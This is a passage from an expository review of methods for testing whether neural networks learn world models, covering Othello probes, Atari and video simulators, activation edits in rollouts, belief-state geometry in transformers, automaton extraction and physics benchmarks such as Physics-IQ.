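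A third experiment kept the rules of Othello but gave every square a second, arbitrary name. The probe directions for the two vocabularies had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, about what unrelated directions would give. After the best rotation of one set onto the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. This comparison needs a control too, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can align even randomly shuffled probes to 0.68.

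Chawla and colleagues then tested how rotating the network's activations affected its predictions. They fitted a single rotation to pairs of activations from the two vocabularies, gave the network ordinary games, and applied the rotation at one layer. The network then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly, and this worked at every layer except the last. The network's two representations of the board therefore differed by little more than a rotation.

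### Two game simulators

Othello networks receive a clean list of moves, while Atari simulators work with images. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied probes to two simulators that predict the images of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next frame's symbols with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces each frame by removing noise in stages. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game console's memory and trained the probes on 10,000 frames per game.

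The table gives the R² of linear probes for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The values for the two simulators come from the best layer.

| Source of the reading | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
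| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes recover the paddle and the game score almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence of learning, because a weighted sum of the pixels recovers them just as well. Only the ball's position can't be read from the input by an equally simple function, as the test requires. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes for both simulators scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

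The untrained network again looks like too weak a comparison. Its R² for the paddle was −1.14, though the paddle can be read almost perfectly from the input pixels. An R² that far below zero usually means the probe fitted noise in its training frames, and a probe better protected against overfitting might have found much more.

Most of what the probes found in IRIS also comes from the first stage, which compresses single images. The R² for the ball's horizontal position was already 0.83 at that stage, and the transformer, which makes the predictions, raised it by 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time, which a probe for a quantity visible in a single frame can't measure. A probe for the ball's velocity would be a better test of the simulator's dynamics.

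Zhang also edited the activations of IRIS in Breakout by pushing them along the probe directions for the ball and the paddle. The further he pushed, the more the predictions changed, with correlations of at least 0.96, and he concludes that the model uses these representations. This is weak evidence because he measured only the size of the change, not whether the ball appeared where the edit should have put it. A long enough push in almost any direction would change the output, and he didn't compare against a random direction. The Othello edits avoided this weakness because the game's rules specified the correct change.

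### Does an edit last?

An edit to an Othello model succeeds if the next move is right, but an edit to a simulator must also last, because the simulator uses each prediction as input for the next. If a tester edits the activations to move a ball, the ball should still be on its new path ten frames later, which would show that the edit reached the state the model carries forward. The change may instead fade if unedited parts of the model's memory restore the old position, or it may grow into something unrelated. If it disappears after one frame, the edit may have changed only the current picture.

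Three preprints from August and September 2026 studied this, two of them by the same pair of researchers. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three simulators, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, on three tasks. Each simulator first received real frames and made four predictions by itself. The researchers then edited its activations once, and it made eight more predictions. A second rollout with the same actions and random noise showed what would have happened without the edit.

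The reference edit replaced the simulator's activations with those the simulator computes from the real observation. A tester can make this edit only when the right answer is already available, so it shows how much improvement is possible at that point in the network. The researchers compared it with ten methods that must infer the edit from training data, including some that use probe directions. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Gains are comparable only within a task.

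| Simulator and task | Reference edit, immediate gain | Reference edit, average over next 8 steps | Best of ten methods, average over next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
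| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine cases, so changes at the edited point affect the simulated future. But the immediate gain is a poor predictor of the lasting gain. In one example from CoinRun, a platform game, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so about a third of the gain remained.

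The ten practical methods mostly had little effect, and the last column overstates that effect because it reports the best of the ten, chosen after seeing the results. One method based on normalized probe directions gave the best lasting result for DIAMOND in CoinRun but made DIAMOND's later predictions in Crafter worse by 1.06 points. A direction that works well for reading a quantity can therefore work poorly for changing it. Many of the gains were also too small to distinguish from zero.

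Yao and colleagues then looked for the part of each simulator that carries an edit's effect into later steps. They restored one part at a time to its unedited value after the first step and measured how much of the later effect disappeared. In DIAMOND, the effect depended mainly on the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, it depended on the recurrent memory, and in STORM, on both the newest latent state and the stored history. A tester who edits or probes only one of these parts may therefore miss where the state is held.

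Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a much simpler world, in which two discs move around a box and sometimes collide. Their network carries a latent state z of 192 numbers and receives positions and velocities directly. They wanted to change one component of a disc's velocity with a single edit:

z′ = z + Uc

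U contains a few fixed directions, and c sets how far the edit moves the latent state along each. The directions came from comparing the latent states after 1,024 pairs of observations that differed only in one velocity. A linear function computed c from the current state of the discs and the requested change. After the edit, the network predicted 12 steps by itself.

The researchers tried several numbers of directions, and four was the smallest that worked. When they repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks, two met all the criteria. In the third, only 71% of rollouts without a collision did, which was too few. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks. Without such comparisons, an attempt to edit positions would have seemed successful, because the intended edit passed the basic test. But a random edit and no edit at all also passed. The shifts were at most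 0.2 in a box 10 units wide, so even an unedited rollout was probably close enough to pass.

Since four directions are enough to make the change, one might expect the network to keep velocity in those four directions. In a follow-up paper, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, show that it doesn't. They tracked the difference δ between the edited and unedited latent states. For small differences, one step of the model changes δ into approximately Jδ, where the matrix J lists how strongly each number in the next latent state depends on each number in the current one. After k steps:

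δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀δ₀

Applying the same matrices to the original four directions gives four new ones at every step. After one step, 86.9–97.4% of the squared length of δ lay in the new directions, and only 0.8–13.7% remained in the original ones. After 12 steps, the new directions still accounted for 87.8–98.3%. In nine networks, restarting the rollout with the predicted difference instead of the real one preserved 74–103% of the improvement from the original edit.

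A tester who checked only the original four directions would therefore conclude that the edit had disappeared, even though it had moved elsewhere in the latent state and still affected the rollout. Checking only directions found by probes may miss an edit in the same way, though Chen and Liu tested only this small world. Another kind of recurrent network gave similar results there, but no one has shown that edits to video simulators behave the same way.

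### One board model or many local rules?

Even if the Othello network has a model of the board and uses it, it may compute the state of the board in a way that looks nothing like the rules of the game. In 2024, Lin and colleagues described neurons that follow narrow rules. One responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This suggests an objection to the idea of a board model, which is that the network may work through many local rules, each covering a few squares and reliable only in common positions.

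Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees predicted activity well (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

They also tested whether the network relies on these neurons. Replacing the neurons' outputs with those of the decision trees hardly changed the network's predictions, but removing the neurons made the predictions much worse. They then switched off only the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions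 in which a different pattern made the same move legal. The network therefore does use pattern-specific rules. But in more than nine out of ten positions with the pattern, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

These findings are compatible with a board model, because we would expect even a perfect implementation of Othello's rules to use many narrow detectors. A move is legal if an unbroken line of the opponent's pieces leads from the chosen square to one of the player's own. Counting every starting square, direction and length, the board has only 960 such lines, so a layer with 2,048 neurons has room for a separate detector for each. A network that can't run a loop may have no better way to apply the rule.

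The local rules seem to use the network's representation of the board rather than replace it. Singh and colleagues' decision trees take the contents of squares as input, and trees that used the board as probes read it from the network did about as well as trees that used the real board. The rule-like neurons are also most common in layers 5 and 6, after the layers in which the board representation forms.

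Other evidence shows that the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where a probe could first read the complete board with the layer where the correct legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, and the network may identify them without computing the colour of every square. It still uses the board in these positions, because edits to the board worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar's 2025 work on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next. No short local rule describes these mechanisms.

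Philosophers have described neural networks in general in similar terms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that general mechanisms and crude rules of thumb operate side by side in the same network. Freeborn (2026) calls the result fractured understanding in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, because competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable only locally.

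In practice, a general procedure and a patchwork of rules differ in rare positions, where the procedure still works but the patchwork fails if no rule applies. The Othello network trained on random games passed the detour test almost every time, so whatever rules it uses leave few gaps. The network trained on tournament games nearly always failed the test. The two networks have the same architecture, so the large gaps in the second one's play must come from its training. A tester therefore can't infer from one network's board how reliable another's will be.

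## How can a model be tested when nobody knows the right state variables?

Researchers could recover the board from the Othello network with linear probes only after they relabelled the pieces, even though Othello has simple, known rules. For a street scene or a page of text, nobody has a complete list of labels to try. A tester can instead describe a state by what an observer would see next, without using hidden quantities such as positions or colours.

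### States made of predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations, in that order, if the agent takes those actions. For a household robot, one test might be "push the door and see it open, then go forward and see a corridor". A predictive state representation is a list of test probabilities from which one can calculate the probability of every other test.

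Their example is a row of five positions that the observer can't see. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and a move past either end has no effect. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the system was already there before the reset, and 0 in all other cases.

Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. An observer could keep track by storing five probabilities, one for each position, but two test probabilities are enough. These are the chance that a reset would give 1 now and the chance that it would after one more float. They are always neighbouring numbers in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. No pair occurs twice, so the pair identifies the number of floats since the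 last reset.

Calculating the next pair from the current one takes a non-linear rule. Littman and colleagues therefore concentrate on lists from which every other test probability follows as a weighted sum, and the row needs five tests for this. Write zₖ for the chance that a reset would give 0 after k more floats. Then, for example:

z₄ = 0.25 − 0.0625 × z₀ + 0.75 × z₂

Right after a reset, z₀ is 0 and z₂ is 0.5, so z₄ is 0.625, which matches the 0.375 chance of a 1 after four floats. The paper's main theorem is that such a list never needs more tests than there are states in the smallest hidden-state model of the same environment.

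The proof constructs the list from the hidden-state model, so it doesn't help a tester who has no such model. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) starts from a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the probability of the test after that history. Two histories are equivalent exactly when their rows are the same, and nothing in the table refers to a hidden state. The table is infinite, so the tester still has to find a few tests that determine the rest. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls this the discovery problem and notes that researchers usually solve it by searching collections of tests for ones whose columns aren't weighted sums of the others.

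### Comparing two models through the same tests

Such a table allows a tester to compare two models whose activations have nothing in common. The tester gives both models the same history h and picks a test, say actions a₁ and a₂ with observations o₁ and o₂. Each model's probability for the test is the product of its predictions for the single steps:

P(o₁ after h and a₁) × P(o₂ after h, a₁, o₁ and a₂)

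Repeating this for many histories and tests gives one table per model, and the tester can compare the tables entry by entry. Because the entries are probabilities, the method also works when noise makes every observation possible in every state, such as when an observer of the five-position row sometimes mishears.

Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, so the tester also needs a table of results from the environment itself. To build it, the tester repeatedly brings the environment to the same history, takes the test's actions and counts the results. With 400 repetitions, a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.025. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real street, where the same history never happens twice. The tester also has to choose the tests, and tests that are too short can miss a difference that appears only several steps later.

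### Belief states and two hidden coins

If the tester does have a model of the environment's hidden workings, they can calculate a belief state after every history and look for it in a network. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins out of sight and calls out the results. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching coins.

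An observer starts with even odds and hears "heads". To update, the observer multiplies the probability of each coin by the chance that this coin gives heads, then divides by the total. The probability of the biased coin becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.643

The person may now switch coins. The biased coin is in use for the next toss if it was in use before and stayed, or if the fair one was in use and the person switched:

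0.9 × 0.643 + 0.1 × 0.357 ≈ 0.614

A second head raises this to 0.693. No run of heads takes it above about 0.805, because the person may have just switched.

A general formula does both steps at once. Let η be the row of current probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table in which row i, column j gives the probability that hidden state i produces the observation x and the system then moves to state j. The new belief is

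η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total. For heads, the table has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.05, 0.45), with the biased coin first. Even odds then give (0.43, 0.27) / 0.70, or 0.614 and 0.386.

Another observer, who doesn't know about the coins, could track only q, the chance that the next toss is heads. It starts at 0.7. After a head, its new value is 1.26 − 0.36/q, and after a tail it is 0.46 + 0.04/(1 − q). This observer predicts exactly as well as the first, because q is always 0.5 plus 0.4 times the probability of the biased coin. The probability of a single test, "the next toss is heads", is therefore a complete state. For the same reason, a linear probe for the probability of the biased coin would succeed on a network that represents only q.

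### A fractal in a transformer's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers. Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

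An observer who knows these rules starts by giving each state a probability of one third. An A raises the probability of A's state to 0.85, and a second A raises it to about 0.975. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each letter shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted one closer to that letter's corner, and the next letter does the same to the result. After many letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts this specific fractal before anyone trains a network.

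The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten previous letters, without showing it the hidden states. They ran it on all possible inputs and fitted a linear function from the 64 activations in the last layer to the three belief probabilities. The function's outputs closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A function fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted function mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so a linear fit doesn't produce the fractal when the activations are unrelated to the beliefs.

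As with the coins, the picture is less conclusive than it looks, because a network that stored only the next-letter probabilities would also pass the test. In Mess3, the chance that the next letter is A is about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability that the process is in A's state. The same holds for B and C, so the next-letter probabilities form the same fractal at a smaller size.

A second process deals with this objection. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then repeats. An observer who joins in the middle must work out where each group of three begins. The observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the beliefs they read from the activations with distances between the true beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95.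 For distances between next-bit probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later bits.

No single layer contained the full pattern in this case. The researchers found it only by joining the activations of all the layers, which also gives the linear function several times as many inputs. Failing to find the pattern wouldn't have been conclusive either, because Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand in 2024, that solves this task perfectly but has no linear record of the beliefs. They also didn't edit the networks, so their results don't show that the networks use the beliefs.

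The biggest limitation is that the true beliefs are calculated from the tables T⁽ˣ⁾, so the tester must already know how the environment works. Infinitely many hidden-state models can also produce the same data, so the tester has to choose one, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to follow the smallest one. In a realistic board game, a full belief state would have more entries than the network has activations, so the network could hold it only in compressed form.

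### Belief states in language models and between agents

A transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel, so it can't apply the update formula one letter at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) develops a theory of how attention, which combines information from different positions, changes the ideal updates.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to six open language models not trained on such processes. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden-state processes, with no explanation. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later activations recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83–0.99 in the best layer.

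Some of that score reflects only the most recent letters. The researchers also gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before, and used the activations to predict what an ideal observer would believe after seeing just the last few letters. In three of the four main examples, the R² was still surprisingly high. The original sequences usually scored higher, and this difference is better evidence than the R² itself. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also gave the beliefs more accurately than the true next-letter probabilities did, but as expected, they didn't in Mess3.

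Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief. Edits in the final third of the layers shifted the predictions to those expected under the new belief, often about as accurately as the unedited model had predicted from the old one. Inserting a random belief did not do this. But changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, and those alone could explain the result. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

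If an environment contains several agents, a single belief state covering all of them can become very large. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that respond to each other's outputs. A joint belief needs a probability for every combination of the two agents' internal states and one agent's latest output. If each state and the output can take three values, that requires 26 numbers. Two separate beliefs, one for each agent, contain the same information in 10 numbers if the agents' states are independent at the start.

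A transformer trained on the agents' combined behaviour held the two beliefs in separate sets of directions, and linear probes recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent removed about 98% of the error that would have remained if the edit had no effect. The method didn't work for every process the researchers tried. They also prove that any pair of data streams can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a good fit doesn't show that two separate agents produced the data.

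In a card game, the hidden state includes the other players' cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player poker. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a small neural network used as a probe did so about 98% of the time. A probe for the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games.

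This is much weaker evidence of a belief state than the fractal. The chance of winning is one number, and very different beliefs about the opponents' cards can give the same number. The probes also worked best in the earliest layers, where a probe with its own hidden layer could have computed much of the answer from the visible cards. A stronger test would compare the network's activations with the full set of probabilities for the opponents' cards, which the tester would have to calculate from the rules and from how the simulated players bet.

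### Aligning networks that were trained separately

A tester who can't calculate the true beliefs can still check whether separately trained networks represent their world in the same way. Yuan and Søgaard did this with their seven Othello models. They took the last-layer activations of two models at the same moments in 1,000 games, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and scored the match by the average cosine similarity after mapping.

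In a harder version, Yuan and Søgaard didn't give the program the pairs. One network learned a map while a second learned to distinguish the mapped activations from real ones. The program then refined the map whose output the second network was worst at distinguishing. They report up to 99% accuracy, and consider this more direct evidence than a probe's score that the models had learned the board, because nobody supplied labels for the squares.

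Measuring alignment in the last layer weakens this conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues proved a linear relation for networks with identical predictions, so good alignment in that layer may show little more than that both models predict the same moves. Alignment in earlier layers, or between models trained on different tasks in the same world, would be more informative.

Two models can also share a mistake. If both grouped boards by their legal moves, as the fine-tuned Othello networks tended to do, they would align well with each other even though both aligned badly with the board. Agreement on single moves can hide weaknesses too. After training on the full set of computer-generated games, all the models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rate was 2.8–6.2% when they had to produce two moves at once.

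Even a perfect alignment can fail to identify which square is which. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so in random games each square behaves exactly like the one opposite. A map learned without matched examples could therefore pair every square with the wrong one and still score perfectly. The tester must supply a few matched examples to connect the shared structure to a real board. The method also requires at least two models and some reason to think that their shared structure comes from the world rather than from their common training data.

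### Extracting an automaton with queries

If an environment has a manageable number of states and fixed rules, a tester can try to reconstruct a model's states from its answers alone. The result is an automaton, a list of states with the moves that lead from one to another. Dana Angluin described the standard procedure in 1987. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire worked on related methods for deterministic environments, and their work influenced Littman and colleagues.

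The procedure fills in a yes-or-no version of the table of histories and tests. For a model of the five-position row, it might look like this, where each entry shows whether the model permits the test after the history:

| History | left | stay | right | left, left | right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| right | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| right, right | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
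| right, right, right | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| right, right, right, right | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

When the only tests are single moves, the second, third and fourth rows are identical, so the program treats these histories as one state. It then finds that another "left" is forbidden after "right, left" but allowed after "right, right, left". The histories "right" and "right, right" can't lead to the same state, so the program adds the test "left, left". A similar contradiction leads it to add the test "right, right", and all five rows are then different.

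The program next proposes an automaton with five states and must check whether it matches the model on every sequence. In Angluin's procedure, a teacher answers this question and supplies a counterexample if the automaton is wrong. The program adds the counterexample to its table and continues. A neural network can't serve as this teacher, because no finite number of tests covers every sequence. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav adapted the procedure to recurrent networks by building a second, rough automaton from the network's activations. When the two automata disagreed on a sequence, the researchers ran it through the network to see which was right. This method finds many errors but doesn't prove that none remain.

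A tester who has one automaton for the model and another for the environment can compare them exactly. A program starts both in their initial states, follows every move and records each pair of states they reach together. If the two states in a pair permit different moves, the automata differ, and the path to that pair is a counterexample. The search ends because there are finitely many pairs, and it doesn't depend on how the states are named.

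This method requires the tester to supply the list of possible moves, a rule that turns the model's probabilities into yes or no, and either the environment's own automaton or a way to query the environment. It works poorly for large or inconsistent models. Othello has far too many board positions to list. A taxi model that treats two routes to the same intersection differently would need more than one state for that intersection, so its automaton could be much larger than the street map and hard to read.

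### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Some systems choose actions but never output predictions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices reveal how the environment works.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and the tester doesn't know this figure. The tester lets the robot choose between two goals by pressing a button. If it presses the left button first, it must then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times. If it presses the right button first, the door must open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot doesn't need to report a probability, because the first button it presses shows which result it is aiming for.

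In ten pushes, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An ideal robot therefore presses the right-hand button when k is 2 or less and the left-hand one when k is 3 or more. The tester raises k from zero, sees the choice change at 3, and estimates the probability of opening as 3/10.

A worse robot gives a less precise estimate. If it only has to succeed half as often as an ideal one, it may choose wrongly when k is 2 or 3, because the two options are close. It still has to choose correctly when k is 1 or 4, where the worse option succeeds less than a fifth as often as the better one. So its choice could change at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More pushes would narrow this range.

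The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation with the same goal. For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1:

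|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an ideal agent, 101 subgoals give an error of at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an ideal one, the same limit requires 1,001 subgoals. Rare events are harder to recover because the error can be large relative to their probability. For P = 0.001 and an ideal agent with 101 subgoals, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions and still be badly wrong about unlikely outcomes.

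Long goals are essential because an agent that only has to achieve the best immediate result can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, as Richens and colleagues also prove.

Agents in one experiment were trained on random experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the estimates would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

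The word "contain" in the title has a narrower meaning here than in work on probes. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the probabilities, so anyone who can query the agent can calculate them. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate record of them in its activations, or that it uses one to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. The new results cover environments that the agent sees only in part, and agents that choose at random. For random choices in a fully visible environment, δ must be less than 1/2. The reason is that an agent which tosses a fair coin between the two buttons succeeds half the time whatever k is. This is always at least half as good as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the tester can estimate P from which button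 the agent prefers. With goals of up to 2n + 1 subgoals, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.07 if δ is 0 and about 0.12 if δ is 0.4. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

To use this method, a tester must already have names for the states, because each goal specifies which state an action should lead to. The agent must accept such goals, and the tester needs evidence that it is good at achieving them. A tester who can get this evidence by letting the agent act and counting its successes can also test the environment directly, for example by pushing the door a few hundred times and counting how often it opens. The method is therefore most useful when the tester can query the agent but cannot access its environment.

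## What do benchmarks of world models measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets research groups compare their models on the same terms. World models have no standard benchmark. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, explains that their goals, designs and uses vary too much for a single task or metric. Existing benchmarks measure how a generated video looks, whether it is physically plausible, whether the model follows commands, whether the model remembers things out of view, or how well an agent learns an unfamiliar world.

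*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) lists 34 benchmarks for world models and video generators. The largest group, of 11, scores the general quality of generated video but doesn't test whether the video obeys physical laws. Another nine have a model answer questions about existing videos and don't test predictions at all.

### Appearance, commands and memory

The Fréchet Video Distance, a common score for appearance, compares the overall statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones. Because it doesn't pair each generated video with a real one, a model can score well even if the events in its videos don't follow from their first frames.

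Other benchmarks test whether a video model follows commands. *AxE* (2026) describes WBench, which gives a model several commands in a row, such as to move through a scene, carry out an action or switch the viewpoint. WorldScore combines measures of control, visual quality and motion across 3,000 scenes, each with a specified camera path. Planning with a model requires it to respond correctly to actions, but this isn't enough, because a model could turn the view left exactly as instructed and still generate a different street every time.

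A tester has to check the model's memory to catch that fault. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes smooth change between neighbouring frames from consistency of the underlying world. Suppose a parked car fades from red to orange over 200 frames. A test of smoothness would miss the change because no two neighbouring frames differ noticeably. Jena and colleagues list few benchmarks for hidden states. One is LIBERO-Mem, in which a robot has to keep track of objects it can't see. Another is ComPhy, in which a model has to work out the masses and charges of objects from how they collide.

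### Comparing a video with a filmed experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests physics directly with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. The benchmark has 396 eight-second videos of 66 small experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a short description of the scene. It generates the next five seconds, and a program compares them with the recording.

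One experiment uses a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The model's input ends when the first domino has tipped but hasn't touched the second. In the recording, the dominoes fall as far as the duck and the rest stay standing. A model that has learned only that rows of dominoes fall over would predict that the whole row falls.

The program treats a pixel as moving when it changes noticeably between frames, and compares where motion occurs in the two videos:

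spatial IoU = number of pixels that move in both videos / number of pixels that move in either video

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose 1,000 pixels move in the recording, and those pixels and another 1,000 move in the generated video because the whole row falls. The score is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. A second measure makes this comparison frame by frame, so timing also matters. A third accounts for how much motion occurs at each point, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth is the squared error of the pixel values.

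Two recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly, with an average spatial IoU of only 0.678. Motamed and colleagues therefore divide a model's result on each of the three motion measures by the result for the second recording, average the three ratios, and subtract the model's extra squared error. A score of 100% means that the generated videos match the first recordings as well as the second recordings do. This is a sensible ceiling because even a perfect simulator couldn't predict the chance differences between two runs.

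The researchers tested eight versions of six models. The best, a version of VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5%.

### Realistic videos with impossible events

Motamed and colleagues also measured how realistic the videos looked. They showed the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same experiment and asked it which was generated. An accuracy near 50% means that the model did about as well as guessing.

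| Model | Generated video identified correctly | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8% |
| VideoPoet, several frames | 77.3% | 29.5% |
| Lumiere, several frames | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Sora's videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones, but they had the lowest physics score of all eight model versions. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but with only eight data points, they could easily have missed one.

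A generated video can look realistic even when the sequence of events is impossible. In one example, the original recording shows someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water, and the flame goes out. In Runway Gen 3's version, a candle appears when the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Every frame is sharp and realistic, so the video would lose few points on a score for appearance.

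Sora's low score reflects cuts between shots as well as physics. Its videos often cut even though the prompt asked for a fixed camera. A cut changes pixels across the whole picture, which the program counts as motion in the wrong places.

### How much of the score is physics?

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test items and found many more faults of this kind. They judged 34.8% of the text prompts unclear. For example, the prompt for a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck didn't indicate the ball's speed. Many models receive only one frame, which shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so these models lacked the information needed to predict what would happen. In 29.8% of the recordings, the researchers found motion that wasn't part of the effect being tested, such as the apparatus turning.

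The revised benchmark has rewritten prompts, none of the irrelevant motion and a new formula. In the original formula, the squared error hardly affects the score. Even Sora, which had the largest error in the first study, lost less than three points because of it. The new formula scores each video as the average of four ratios, each capped at 1, so all four measures count equally.

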